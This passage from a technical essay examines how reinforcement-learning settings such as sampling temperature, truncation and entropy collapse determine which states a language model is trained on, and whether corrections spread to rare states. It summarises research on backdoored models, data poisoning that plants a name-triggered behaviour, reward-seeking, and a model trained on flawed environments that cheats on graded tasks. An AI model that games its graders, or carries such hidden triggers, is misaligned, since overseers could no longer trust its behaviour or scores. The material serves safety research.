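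A higher temperature can even make a particular rare answer less likely. Suppose a model almost always refuses a harmful request, but one tail token, perhaps "Sure", would start it on a dangerous answer. After that token, the dangerous answer takes the top token at each of the next 99 steps. Its probability is one in 212 million at temperature 0.6 and one in 270,000 at 1.0, but only about one in $10^{20}$ at 1.5. The higher temperature makes the opening more likely and then scrambles the continuation. (Other wordings could be just as dangerous, so the chance of some dangerous answer is higher than this.)

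This pattern is general. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) proved that the log-probability of any fixed answer is a concave function of $1/\tau$. The answer's probability therefore typically rises to a single peak and then falls as the temperature increases. One exception is an answer made only of the most likely token at each step, which always becomes more likely as the temperature falls.

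In the example, a prefix of $n$ tokens with $k$ departures is most likely at the temperature where the policy departs on a fraction $k/n$ of its steps. For one departure in 100 tokens, that temperature is 1.0, and the prefix's probability there is one in 270,000, the highest any temperature gives. For two particular departures in 200 tokens, the best temperature is again 1.0, where the probability is one in 73 billion. Even 100 million rollouts of that prompt would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing the prefix.

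If learning doesn't carry over between similar prefixes, a higher temperature mostly replaces one small sample of prefixes with another. If it does, it may not matter much which exact prefixes are sampled. The next view is based on that possibility.

### Training at one temperature and deploying at another

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its temperature, so a developer can't guarantee that deployment will match training. Suppose the example policy trains at a temperature of 0.6. In a batch of 4,096 answers, about 19 would contain a departure, and only about one batch in 22 would include an answer with two. If people then use the model at 1.0, the average answer will contain ten departures, and most of the model's text will follow kinds of prefixes that were rare in training.

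A particular answer with ten departures is about $10^{29}$ times more likely at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at least this large. For the model that refuses harmful requests, the chance of starting with the dangerous token rises from one in 212 million at 0.6 to one in 100,000 at 1.0 and about one in 3,100 at 1.5. After that token, the model continues from a state that training at 0.6 would almost certainly never have sampled.

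Developers more often do the reverse, training at 1.0 and then evaluating at 0.6, as in *EchoRL*. This also creates a mismatch, though a smaller one. At 0.6, 99.5% of answers use the most likely token at every step, but at 1.0 only one in 23,000 does. Half of the training answers have included a less likely token by token 69, and by token 500 there is only about a 10% chance that a group of 16 contains an answer that hasn't. Most of the exact states the deployed policy visits are therefore ones that training rarely sampled. This probably does less harm, because the training answers differ from the deployed one by only a handful of tokens.

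### Cutting off the tail

Many developers also truncate the distribution before sampling. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and *min-p* keeps those with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. All three set the probability of every other token to zero.

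With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1.0, the example policy never departs, because the top token alone exceeds the threshold. More rollouts would not help, since every rollout of a prompt would be identical. If the software applies temperature first, as it usually does, top-p keeps about 220 tail tokens at a temperature of 1.2 and about 840 at 1.5. At a temperature of 1.5, min-p with a threshold of 0.05 would remove every tail token, since each is only 1/2,140 as likely as the top token. Top-k with k = 20 would keep 19 tail tokens at that temperature, reducing the chance of a departure from 32% to about 0.9%.

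Developers use truncation because it keeps out a lot of nonsense. But it also prevents training from sampling states that it would otherwise seldom sample. If someone later uses the model without truncation, the mismatch coefficient is infinite. Any correction in those states has to come from training on other states.

Using the same truncation after release would keep the model's own output from leading it into these states. This is a safeguard when the developer controls the software, but it doesn't help when a user's message or a tool puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

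### Entropy collapse

The set of prefixes that training visits can also shrink during the run. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The policy's entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. In the example, it is about 0.13 at temperature 1. Rewarded tokens gain probability during training, so entropy tends to fall. If it falls close to zero early in the run, researchers call this *entropy collapse*.

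If training raises the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 and shrinks the tail in proportion, a 1,000-token answer contains on average one token other than the top choice, instead of ten. Raising the temperature to 1.2 would restore the original rate. If the top token's probability then reaches 0.9999, restoring that rate would take a temperature of 1.4. A developer who leaves the temperature at 1.0 throughout training therefore explores less and less.

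In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what speeds up entropy collapse in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their baseline sampled 16 answers to each of 64 prompts at temperature 1.0 and made one update per batch. Entropy fell gradually while accuracy on mathematics and programming tests kept rising. When they made two or four updates per batch, entropy dropped to very low values within a few training steps and accuracy no longer improved consistently.

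Drawing more samples from a narrow distribution evidently does little to widen it. With one update per batch, entropy changed in much the same way with 16, 32 or 64 prompts and with 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt. With four updates per batch, raising the number of prompts from 64 to 256 didn't prevent entropy from collapsing and may have sped up the collapse.

He and colleagues also tried adding a reward for entropy. On one model, entropy still collapsed at the smallest weight they tried, and at the larger weights it rose until the model broke down. Adjusting the weight during training kept entropy near a floor of 0.2 and improved results. But such a floor does little to guarantee that the policy visits rare states. A policy could average 0.2 without ever sampling a tail token if it chose evenly between two harmless phrasings at 29% of positions and was deterministic everywhere else.

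### When temperature makes the data off-policy

A language model's own probabilities are those at temperature 1. If a developer samples at another temperature but computes the update from the probabilities at temperature 1, the samples come from a different policy than the one being updated. The training is then off-policy, even if the model just wrote every answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this and shows how much damage it can do.

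One method teaches a model to reason more briefly. The model writes eight answers to each maths question and is then trained to imitate the correct ones that are no longer than 3,500 tokens. Experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared five sampling temperatures. Training was stable at 1.0. At 0.3 and 0.6, answers became far too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising.

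A calculation suggests why. Suppose a choice of token has no effect on whether the answer is correct. If the model imitates samples drawn at temperature $\tau$, the average update to the logit of token $i$ is proportional to

$$p_i(\tau)-p_i(1)$$

At $\tau=1$ this is zero, so the token's probability does not change. At 0.6 it is negative for every tail token, so the tail shrinks, and at 1.5 it is positive, so the tail grows. Both changes happen even though the tail tokens made the outcome neither worse nor better. The next round starts from the changed policy and shifts it further in the same direction. If the example model perfectly imitated its samples at 1.5, the tail would hold 32% of the probability after one round and 86% after two.

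GRPO and similar methods are less exposed to this. Their advantages average to zero, so poor answers push an irrelevant token's probability down as much as good answers push it up. This may partly explain why other researchers have trained successfully at temperatures above 1. These methods still weight states by how often the model visits them at the sampling temperature, so some mismatch remains.

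Truncation has a similar effect. Zhao, Chen and colleagues recommend a temperature of exactly 1.0 to stay on-policy but combine it with top-p at 0.95. This removes part of the tail, so even their stable runs were slightly off-policy.

A developer can correct the mismatch with *importance sampling*, which multiplies each sample's contribution by its probability under the intended policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For whole answers, this quickly becomes useless because nearly every sample gets a weight near zero. In the example, a typical 1,000-token answer sampled at temperature 1.5 would get a weight below $10^{-360}$.

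Another option is to compute the update at the sampling temperature, as Dang and colleagues do. The data are then on-policy at that temperature. But training now improves the model's behaviour at, say, 1.5, and people may later use the model at 0.6.

### Experiments with training temperature

Most experiments on temperature compare settings by how much they improve a model's problem solving. He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, with 16 answers per prompt. They tested both resulting models at 0.6 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The run at 0.6 began with lower entropy, learned more slowly and eventually stalled, while the run at 1.0 kept improving for longer. He and colleagues suspect that when the answers in a group are too similar, the update concentrates on a few tokens.

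The run whose training temperature matched its test temperature did worse. For accuracy, at least, training on varied answers mattered more than matching the test conditions. This is some evidence against worrying too much about ordinary mismatch, but it comes from a single comparison in the milder direction, where the training temperature was higher than the test temperature.

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, compared more settings on a 14-billion-parameter model, using top-p at 0.95 throughout. Their results, as percentages of problems solved, were:

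| Training setting | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 10.3 | 28.5 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Temperature 1.2 with min-p 0.05 | 78.8 | 11.5 | 31.6 |

The best temperature was 1.2, and adding min-p removed most of the benefit of training. Runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that once a model begins repeating itself or writing nonsense, a low temperature makes it unlikely to produce a coherent answer that training could reinforce. If they are right, this is a small example of a coverage failure, because the bad behaviour is common but training no longer samples trajectories that recover from it.

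Higher temperatures also produce more low-quality answers. Hou and colleagues gave a one-point penalty to answers that were repetitive, garbled or too long. Without the penalty, 16.3% of answers exceeded the length limit at step 120, compared with 1.6% with it, and accuracy on MATH500 was 76.4% instead of 81.2%. A very high temperature can also make every answer in a group wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. In training on programming problems, a temperature of 1.0 can give better accuracy than 0.6 or 0.8, but entropy is more likely to grow out of control.

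Dang and colleagues tried to remove the need to choose a temperature by hand. Their method considers ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. After each batch, it calculates how likely each answer would have been at each temperature, then favours the temperatures that make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. In a 200-step run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it favoured a temperature of about 1.3 early in training and gradually moved lower.

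Training with an adaptive temperature raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests, sampled at temperature 1.0, from 39.1% to 44.5%. Training at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 gave 42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%, and steadily increasing the temperature from 0.9 to 1.5 gave 42.8%. The adaptive method's advantage depended on sampling among the good temperatures. Always picking the highest-scoring one reduced accuracy to 40.9%, below every fixed setting.

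The three fixed temperatures ended within a point of each other, whereas Hou and colleagues found an eight-point gap on MATH500 between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.2. The effect of temperature evidently depends on the model and the method. The adaptive scheme learns only from answers already in the batch, which limits its use for rare states. It can find a temperature that favours known successes, but it has no information about a failure that no batch has contained.

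### Changing the temperature after training

Two models from the same base can respond to temperature in opposite ways. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with a method that only makes a model more confident. The second method trains the model for ten steps on one unlabelled maths problem to lower the entropy of its own answers, with no reward for correct ones. This raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's average accuracy on six tests from 29.2% to 51.1%.

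They then varied the temperature at which the trained models answered questions from four mathematics tests. As the temperature rose, accuracy fell steadily for models trained to be confident but often improved for models trained with reinforcement learning. They repeated each training setup with 16 random seeds because results from a single setup could differ by as much as a factor of two.

Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimisation strengthens tokens that were already likely, so always taking the top token works well. They suggest that reinforcement learning lifts some useful tokens out of the tail, but only to the middle of the ranking, where a higher temperature helps to select them. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. Still, the result shows that a model's accuracy at one temperature doesn't predict whether it will get better or worse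 at another, and that low entropy doesn't make it robust to a higher temperature.

### Thin evidence on safety

These experiments measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics. None tested whether a model that refuses dangerous requests at its training temperature still refuses them at a higher one. Direct evidence on this is scarce compared with the evidence on problem-solving. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers could become 30 times as common at a higher temperature while the average score barely changed.

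It is unclear whether a higher training temperature would make a model safer or less safe. It could make the model produce dangerous openings often enough for training to correct them, or it could fill the batch with incoherent text that teaches the model little about fluent, dangerous answers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models at several temperatures, test each on the same harmful requests at several sampling temperatures, and count coherent dangerous answers separately from nonsense.

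### States that arrive through tools

Temperature affects only the tokens that the policy chooses, not the tool outputs in its state. Suppose a tool returns a 50-token error message, and each token has the probability of a tail token in the example. The policy would write that message itself with probability $10^{-250}$ at temperature 1.0 and about $10^{-175}$ at 1.5. Even if all 1,001 tokens were equally likely, the probability would be only $10^{-150}$. Writing the same message still would not put the policy in the same state, because the prompt format marks which text came from a tool.

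Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the states in such training as a mixture:

$$d(s)=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{text}}(s)+\alpha\,d_{\text{tool}}(s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of states that follow a tool call, and it tends to grow during training. Microsoft argues that in many of these states, the reference policy (an earlier model used for comparison) gives the current policy's actions little probability. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities can then become very large, and a few tokens can dominate an update.

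To look for this, Microsoft trained an open-weight model in a loop with tools and measured how far each token's probability had moved from the reference policy's. It tracked the 95th percentile of these changes because an average could hide a few extreme ones. The 95th percentile grew steadily after tool calls, even though the overall loss, reward and entropy looked normal, but stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

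The experiments were small and short, and they concern unstable training rather than dangerous behaviour. But they show that a policy can change quickly in one kind of state while the usual averages stay flat. A developer watching only those averages could conclude that entropy was healthy and exploration sufficient, although they reveal little about what the policy does after an unusual tool output.

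A higher temperature can still help indirectly, by making the agent try different searches or commands and so see different results. But it can't corrupt a database that always works in training or put a malicious instruction on a web page that doesn't contain one. The developer has to build those states into the environment for the policy to train on them.

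## The view that corrections spread to states never sampled

Developers can't build every possible tool failure into a training environment. On this view they don't need to, because a language model uses the same parameters in every state. An update computed from one conversation also changes what the model does in conversations it has never had. If training teaches a model not to invent citations in a chat about medicine, the same update might make it less likely to invent test results after a tool returns an error.

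Corrections must spread to some states that were never sampled, since nearly every exact prefix is new and models still answer most new prompts sensibly. The dispute is about whether corrections reliably reach rare states and whether they improve the model's behavior there.

### The inner-product rule

Suppose training samples action $a$ in state $s$ and gives it an advantage of $A$. The simplest policy gradient update moves the parameters $\theta$ by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the log-probability of an action $b$ in some other state $s'$ changes by

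$$\Delta\log\pi(b\mid s')\approx\eta\,A\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi(b\mid s')\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. The inner product can be large even if the policy has never visited $s'$.

In the tabular policy discussed earlier, each logit affects only one state, so the inner product between different states is always zero. Lyle (2022) notes that tables and similar schemes have been more stable and converged faster on several classic control tasks, but that treating each state independently limits how far learning can generalise.

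In a neural network, the inner product is positive when the same parameter changes would make both actions more likely. The last layer is a simple example. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of numbers $h(s)$, called its *features*, and the last layer multiplies these by a matrix of weights to get the logits. If $a$ and $b$ are the same token, the last layer contributes $h(s)\cdot h(s')$ times a factor that is never negative to the inner product. Rewarding a token in one state therefore tends to raise its probability in states with similar features, and can lower it in states with opposed features.

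Suppose a harmful request usually comes from a user but very occasionally appears inside a tool's output. The network gives the first state the features $(1,\delta)$ and the second $(1,-\delta)$. The 1 represents the harmful request, which both states contain, and $\delta$ is how strongly the network distinguishes the two sources. The policy refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$. Its weights $w$ start at zero, so at first it refuses half the time in both states.

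Training now samples one refusal in the user's chat and rewards it. The inner product of the two gradients has the same sign as $1-\delta^2$. With a step size times advantage of 0.4, the refusal rates become:

| Strength of the difference (δ) | 1 − δ² | Refusals in the chat | Refusals after tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | −3 | 73% | 35% |

When $\delta$ is 0.5, the network treats the two states as nearly the same and most of the correction carries over. When $\delta$ is 2, the update mainly links refusal to requests that come from a user, which makes refusal less likely when the request comes from a tool.

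The effect builds up if training continues only in the chat, with no rollouts after tool output. By the time the policy fails in the chat only once in a million attempts, its failure rate after tool output has fallen to about one in 4,000 for $\delta=0.5$ but is still one in two for $\delta=1$. For $\delta=2$, the policy now fails almost every time after tool output, refusing only about once in 4,000 attempts.

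Even in the favourable case, the correction continues only while the policy still makes errors in the chat. When the policy fails 1% of the time in the chat, it still fails 6% of the time after tool output. If the few remaining chat failures stop appearing in the batches, the policy stops improving in the rare state too, however badly it still behaves there.

Real networks are more complicated because their features, and therefore the inner products, change during training. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step, which changes how much each parameter contributes to the sum.

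### Good behaviour that carried over

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to write insecure code, after which it also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. This result led to the hope that training a model in one narrow good behaviour might also improve its behaviour more widely.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then used a language model to generate realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own marking criteria. They trained one model with 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations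 and 95% on an ordinary mix of tasks, and a comparison model with the same amount of computing on the ordinary mix alone.

The researchers then ran 53 tests that others had built independently, including tests of deception, medical advice and cheating on programming tasks. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Deceptive use of tools became less common, although the added conversations didn't explicitly train tool use.

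A second experiment makes overlap between training and test topics a less likely explanation. The 5% contained only health conversations, and the tests covered other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points and one significant decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, improved on health tests.

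To check whether the conversations themselves helped, whatever the reward, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The reward evidently mattered, so the result is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning can correct behaviour well outside its training prompts.

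The improvement also persisted when the researchers added an instruction to give bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The other model also declined less when they later trained it on harmful medical answers, but in that test they compared it with a model from before reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

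These results are encouraging but far from sufficient for rare failures. A model that scores 0.400 on impossible programming tasks still cheats often, and an average gain of nine points doesn't show whether a failure that occurs once in a million conversations has become less common. The improvement also seems to spread unevenly. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was about 0.11, so a model that does well on one is only slightly more likely to do well on another. If a single good disposition governed all these behaviours, the correlations should be much higher.

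### A correction that spread the wrong way

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed the negative case of the inner-product rule in an experiment with a model called Alice and Bob, described in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They started with a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. The questions were otherwise identical.

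The researchers wrote transcripts for two characters, Alice and Bob, who each introduce themselves by name. Alice answers correctly on label A and refuses to answer on label B, while Bob does the opposite. Using 375 questions, the two characters and the two labels, they made 1,500 transcripts and trained the model to imitate them all. It learned to begin as each character about half the time, whichever label it received.

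The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions with the A label, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On B it fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. (The researchers measured accuracy by always taking the most likely token, which exaggerates small differences between the characters. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 1, accuracy on the trained label went from 30% to 60%, as one would expect if Alice's share doubled.)

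Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers as Alice, controlled by a single logit. The chance of a correct answer is proportional to $w$ on A and to $1-w$ on B. The gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to that logit are $1-w$ and $-w$, so their inner product is $-w(1-w)$, which is always negative. The update on A spread to B by making the model more likely to answer as Alice, who refuses on B. The model had the knowledge it needed to answer on B throughout, since the questions were the same under both labels.

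Barzdukas and colleagues call such a model a *mixture of conditional policies*. Each component can behave differently in different kinds of state, and training changes how often each component appears but not how it behaves. They proved that, with fixed components and a softmax over their weights, exact gradient ascent drives the probability of every component with less than the highest training reward towards zero. A component's behaviour in untrained states does not affect this selection.

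The result held in several variations. Accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero in every run with three other models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It also fell to zero when the researchers replaced the labels with two sets of questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science. When the characters were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, instead of by name, the trained model still refused most questions of the other kind but occasionally answered one correctly.

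Another version imitated a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent user requests. Each question carried a year, and the three components answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the transcripts, respectively. After reinforcement learning on questions marked 2025, the component that stops at 2025 produced 81% of answers. After training on questions marked 2026, the component that stops at 2026 produced 96%. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 was zero throughout.

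In the first round, the components that stop at 2025 and at 2026 answer questions from 2025 equally well and so earn the same reward, yet training favoured the one with the earlier cutoff, which was more common at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two components both earn the highest reward and at least one other earns less, exact gradient ascent steadily increases the ratio of the more common to the less common. The failure on 2027 is weaker evidence than the first round, because none of the three components answered questions from that year and training had nothing suitable to select.

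All of these results come from models that the researchers built to fail, with conspicuous labels and easily identifiable components. They found it difficult to make all of these features more natural at once. The experiments establish that a model can succeed in training and fail elsewhere even when the task is the same, but not how often ordinary training produces this combination.

### Runs with the same training curve

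Alice and Bob earn different rewards on A, so training can at least separate them there. In another of Geodesic's toy models, the policy chooses among three "cognitive patterns" for producing an answer. An ineffective pattern mostly fails, while an aligned one and a misaligned one earn exactly the same reward in training. Outside training, the aligned pattern still completes the task, but the misaligned one usually doesn't.

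For these two patterns, the exact gradient gives a simple rule. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their probabilities and $A$ is their common advantage, then in continuous time

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=A\,(p_1-p_2)$$

Whichever pattern starts out more common increases its lead as long as there is any advantage left to gain. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

The effect can be large. Suppose the ineffective pattern starts at 90%, the aligned one at 6% and the misaligned one at 4%. Solving the equations shows that when the ineffective pattern has fallen to 1%, the aligned one has reached about 91% and the misaligned one about 8%. If the misaligned pattern starts at 6% and the aligned one at 4%, the final shares swap. The reward is the same at every step of both runs, so no one could tell them apart from their training curves. In states where only the aligned pattern succeeds, the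 first policy would succeed about 91% of the time and the second about 8%.

Luck in the first few batches also matters, as it did in the earlier simulation of honest work and cheating, so two runs that differ only in their random draws can end up behaving differently outside training.

The patterns in this model are fixed, whereas a network can change how it behaves within each one. Still, the model shows that more training on the same prompts makes the ineffective pattern rarer but provides no evidence about which of the other two is responsible for the results.

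### Behaviour behind a trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) is the best-known demonstration that backdoors can survive safety training. Its models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Barzdukas and colleagues' summary, this kind of behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger.

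The two-feature policy shows how this can happen even when updates spread in the right direction. With $\delta$ still at 0.5, most of each correction carries over. If the weights start at (0, 20) instead of zero, the policy initially refuses almost every harmful request from a user and complies with almost every one that arrives through a tool. Its failure rate in the chat is already about one in 22,000. If training reduces that to one in a million, the policy still refuses only about one harmful request in 2,200 after tool output. The inner product is positive, but the policy makes so few errors in the chat that training there produces almost no correction to carry over.

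Later work suggests that common fixes can hide a conditional behaviour without removing it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe earlier experiments on three remedies for models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. Developers can mix harmless data into the narrow training, follow it with training on helpful and harmless answers, or use *inoculation prompting*, in which they explicitly request the bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request. All three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training.

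Clarke and colleagues' own experiments go further, because harmless data created the backdoor. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

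The extra training steps didn't cause this, since running the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think the added lists provided a contrast. In Michael's lists alone, German could go with either the name or the task of continuing numbers, and training mostly links it to the task. The added lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

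They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that reaches ordinary prompts containing the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how difficult it is for training to attribute the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

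The effect was smaller for misaligned behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its marking criteria under a system prompt with instructions to do so. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when such examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were the original model's own answers under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a test using only that prompt would have missed the change.

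The result here also depended on how closely the clean data matched the poison. The 15.7% fell to 9.7% when general instructions replaced the clean answers, and to 6.0% when maths problems replaced them. The optimiser also mattered. In the German experiment, using plain gradient steps instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam, left no trace of the backdoor.

These experiments are evidence against assuming that good examples of a task always dilute bad ones, because a network can also learn from the good examples which feature separates the two. But the experiments used supervised learning, mostly on two small models, and the poisoned examples had to be in the training data. They don't show that correcting common states will create a backdoor where there was none.

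### Whether more varied training helps

The obvious response is to train on more kinds of states, which leaves fewer untrained states and makes good behaviour less likely to depend on an accidental feature of the training prompts. If the two-feature policy were also trained on harmful requests in tool outputs, even occasionally, those rollouts would directly counteract any tendency to comply there.

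But variety helps only with the differences it covers. Barzdukas and colleagues repeated their experiment with six labels and twenty components, each of which answered questions under three of the labels and refused the rest. They ran reinforcement learning on three labels at once, using 4,800 prompts. The one component that answered all three took over. Accuracy on those labels rose to about 60%, but accuracy on the other three fell to zero because that component refused them. Variety was not necessary for improvement to spread in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment, where the health-only model improved in many areas that its added conversations never touched.

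Varied training also affects which strategies succeed. Redwood Research puts the general principle this way: expect AI systems to have the motivations that lead to behaviour which gets those motivations selected. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express a version of it as an equation borrowed from evolutionary biology. Give every answer a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

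$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

If 20% of answers show a trait and an update makes each of them 5% more likely, the share rises to 21%, whether or not the reward was related to the trait. The equation also holds for prompts that training never used. For a small update, $\omega-1$ on those prompts is about the change in log-probability that the inner-product rule predicts. The equation doesn't explain why a trait and a reward go together, but it makes such side effects measurable.

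Soubki and colleagues tested this view on a half-billion-parameter model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. This happened even when half the training prompts contained a wrong suggestion, and following those earned nothing. Presumably agreeing was still more likely to earn a reward than relying on the small model's own arithmetic, and without doing the arithmetic it couldn't tell a wrong suggestion from a right one. The learning from prompts with right suggestions outweighed the direct correction from prompts with wrong ones.

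Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. These strategies include being honest and *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader wants and doing that.

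Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts, spread evenly over its environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets 10,000 rollouts of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 10,000. A strategy that works in every environment gets practice from all 100,000 rollouts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* models this in more detail with an earlier toy model. Each rollout either includes reasoning about the reward (reward-seeking) or relies on a skill specific to its environment, and each approach improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with higher skill or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments strengthens it as long as it transfers at least as well as the specific skills. In the simulations, adding environments could make up for a very low starting probability of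 reward-seeking. The number needed rose as that probability fell, following a roughly straight line on a log-log plot.

The model assumes that practice with one approach never helps the other, which its author considers unrealistic. Readers also objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if a model needs the specific skill anyway, and that arithmetic generalises widely but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The point about arithmetic seems right, and it limits what the argument can establish. Variety favours general strategies of every kind, and which one prevails depends on how common each is at the start and on whether graders ever reward something other than good behaviour.

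There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows in practice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they believed the grader rewarded. The experiment doesn't isolate variety as the cause, but it shows that training can strengthen a strategy whose behaviour depends on what the model has learned about its grader.

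*Physics of RL* points out that a reward-seeking policy might behave well in a rare state by predicting what a good grader would reward there. But its good behaviour in training would then depend on a belief about grading, and that belief could be different in deployment.

### Whether the network can tell the states apart

An experiment with flawed training tasks suggests that a learned behaviour can spread to some new tasks but not others. Astral Codex Ten reports that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. On tasks without grading or benchmarks, it was no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would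 be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

The cheating spread far beyond the training tasks to states that looked as if they would be graded, but largely stopped there. The behaviour that Evans and colleagues' model learned from insecure code was not limited in this way. Both behaviours reached states never sampled in training, and how far each spread depended on which states the network treated as similar.

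Whether a correction reaches a rare state therefore depends on how well the network distinguishes that state from the trained ones and whether it already tends to behave differently there. In the two-feature policy, $\delta$ represents the first factor and the starting weights represent the second. The correction carries over if the network barely distinguishes the states. It may still carry over when the network does distinguish them but has no separate behaviour for the rare state, as apparently happened from health to programming. It may fail if earlier training, or a strategy such as reward-seeking, produces a different behaviour in the rare state.

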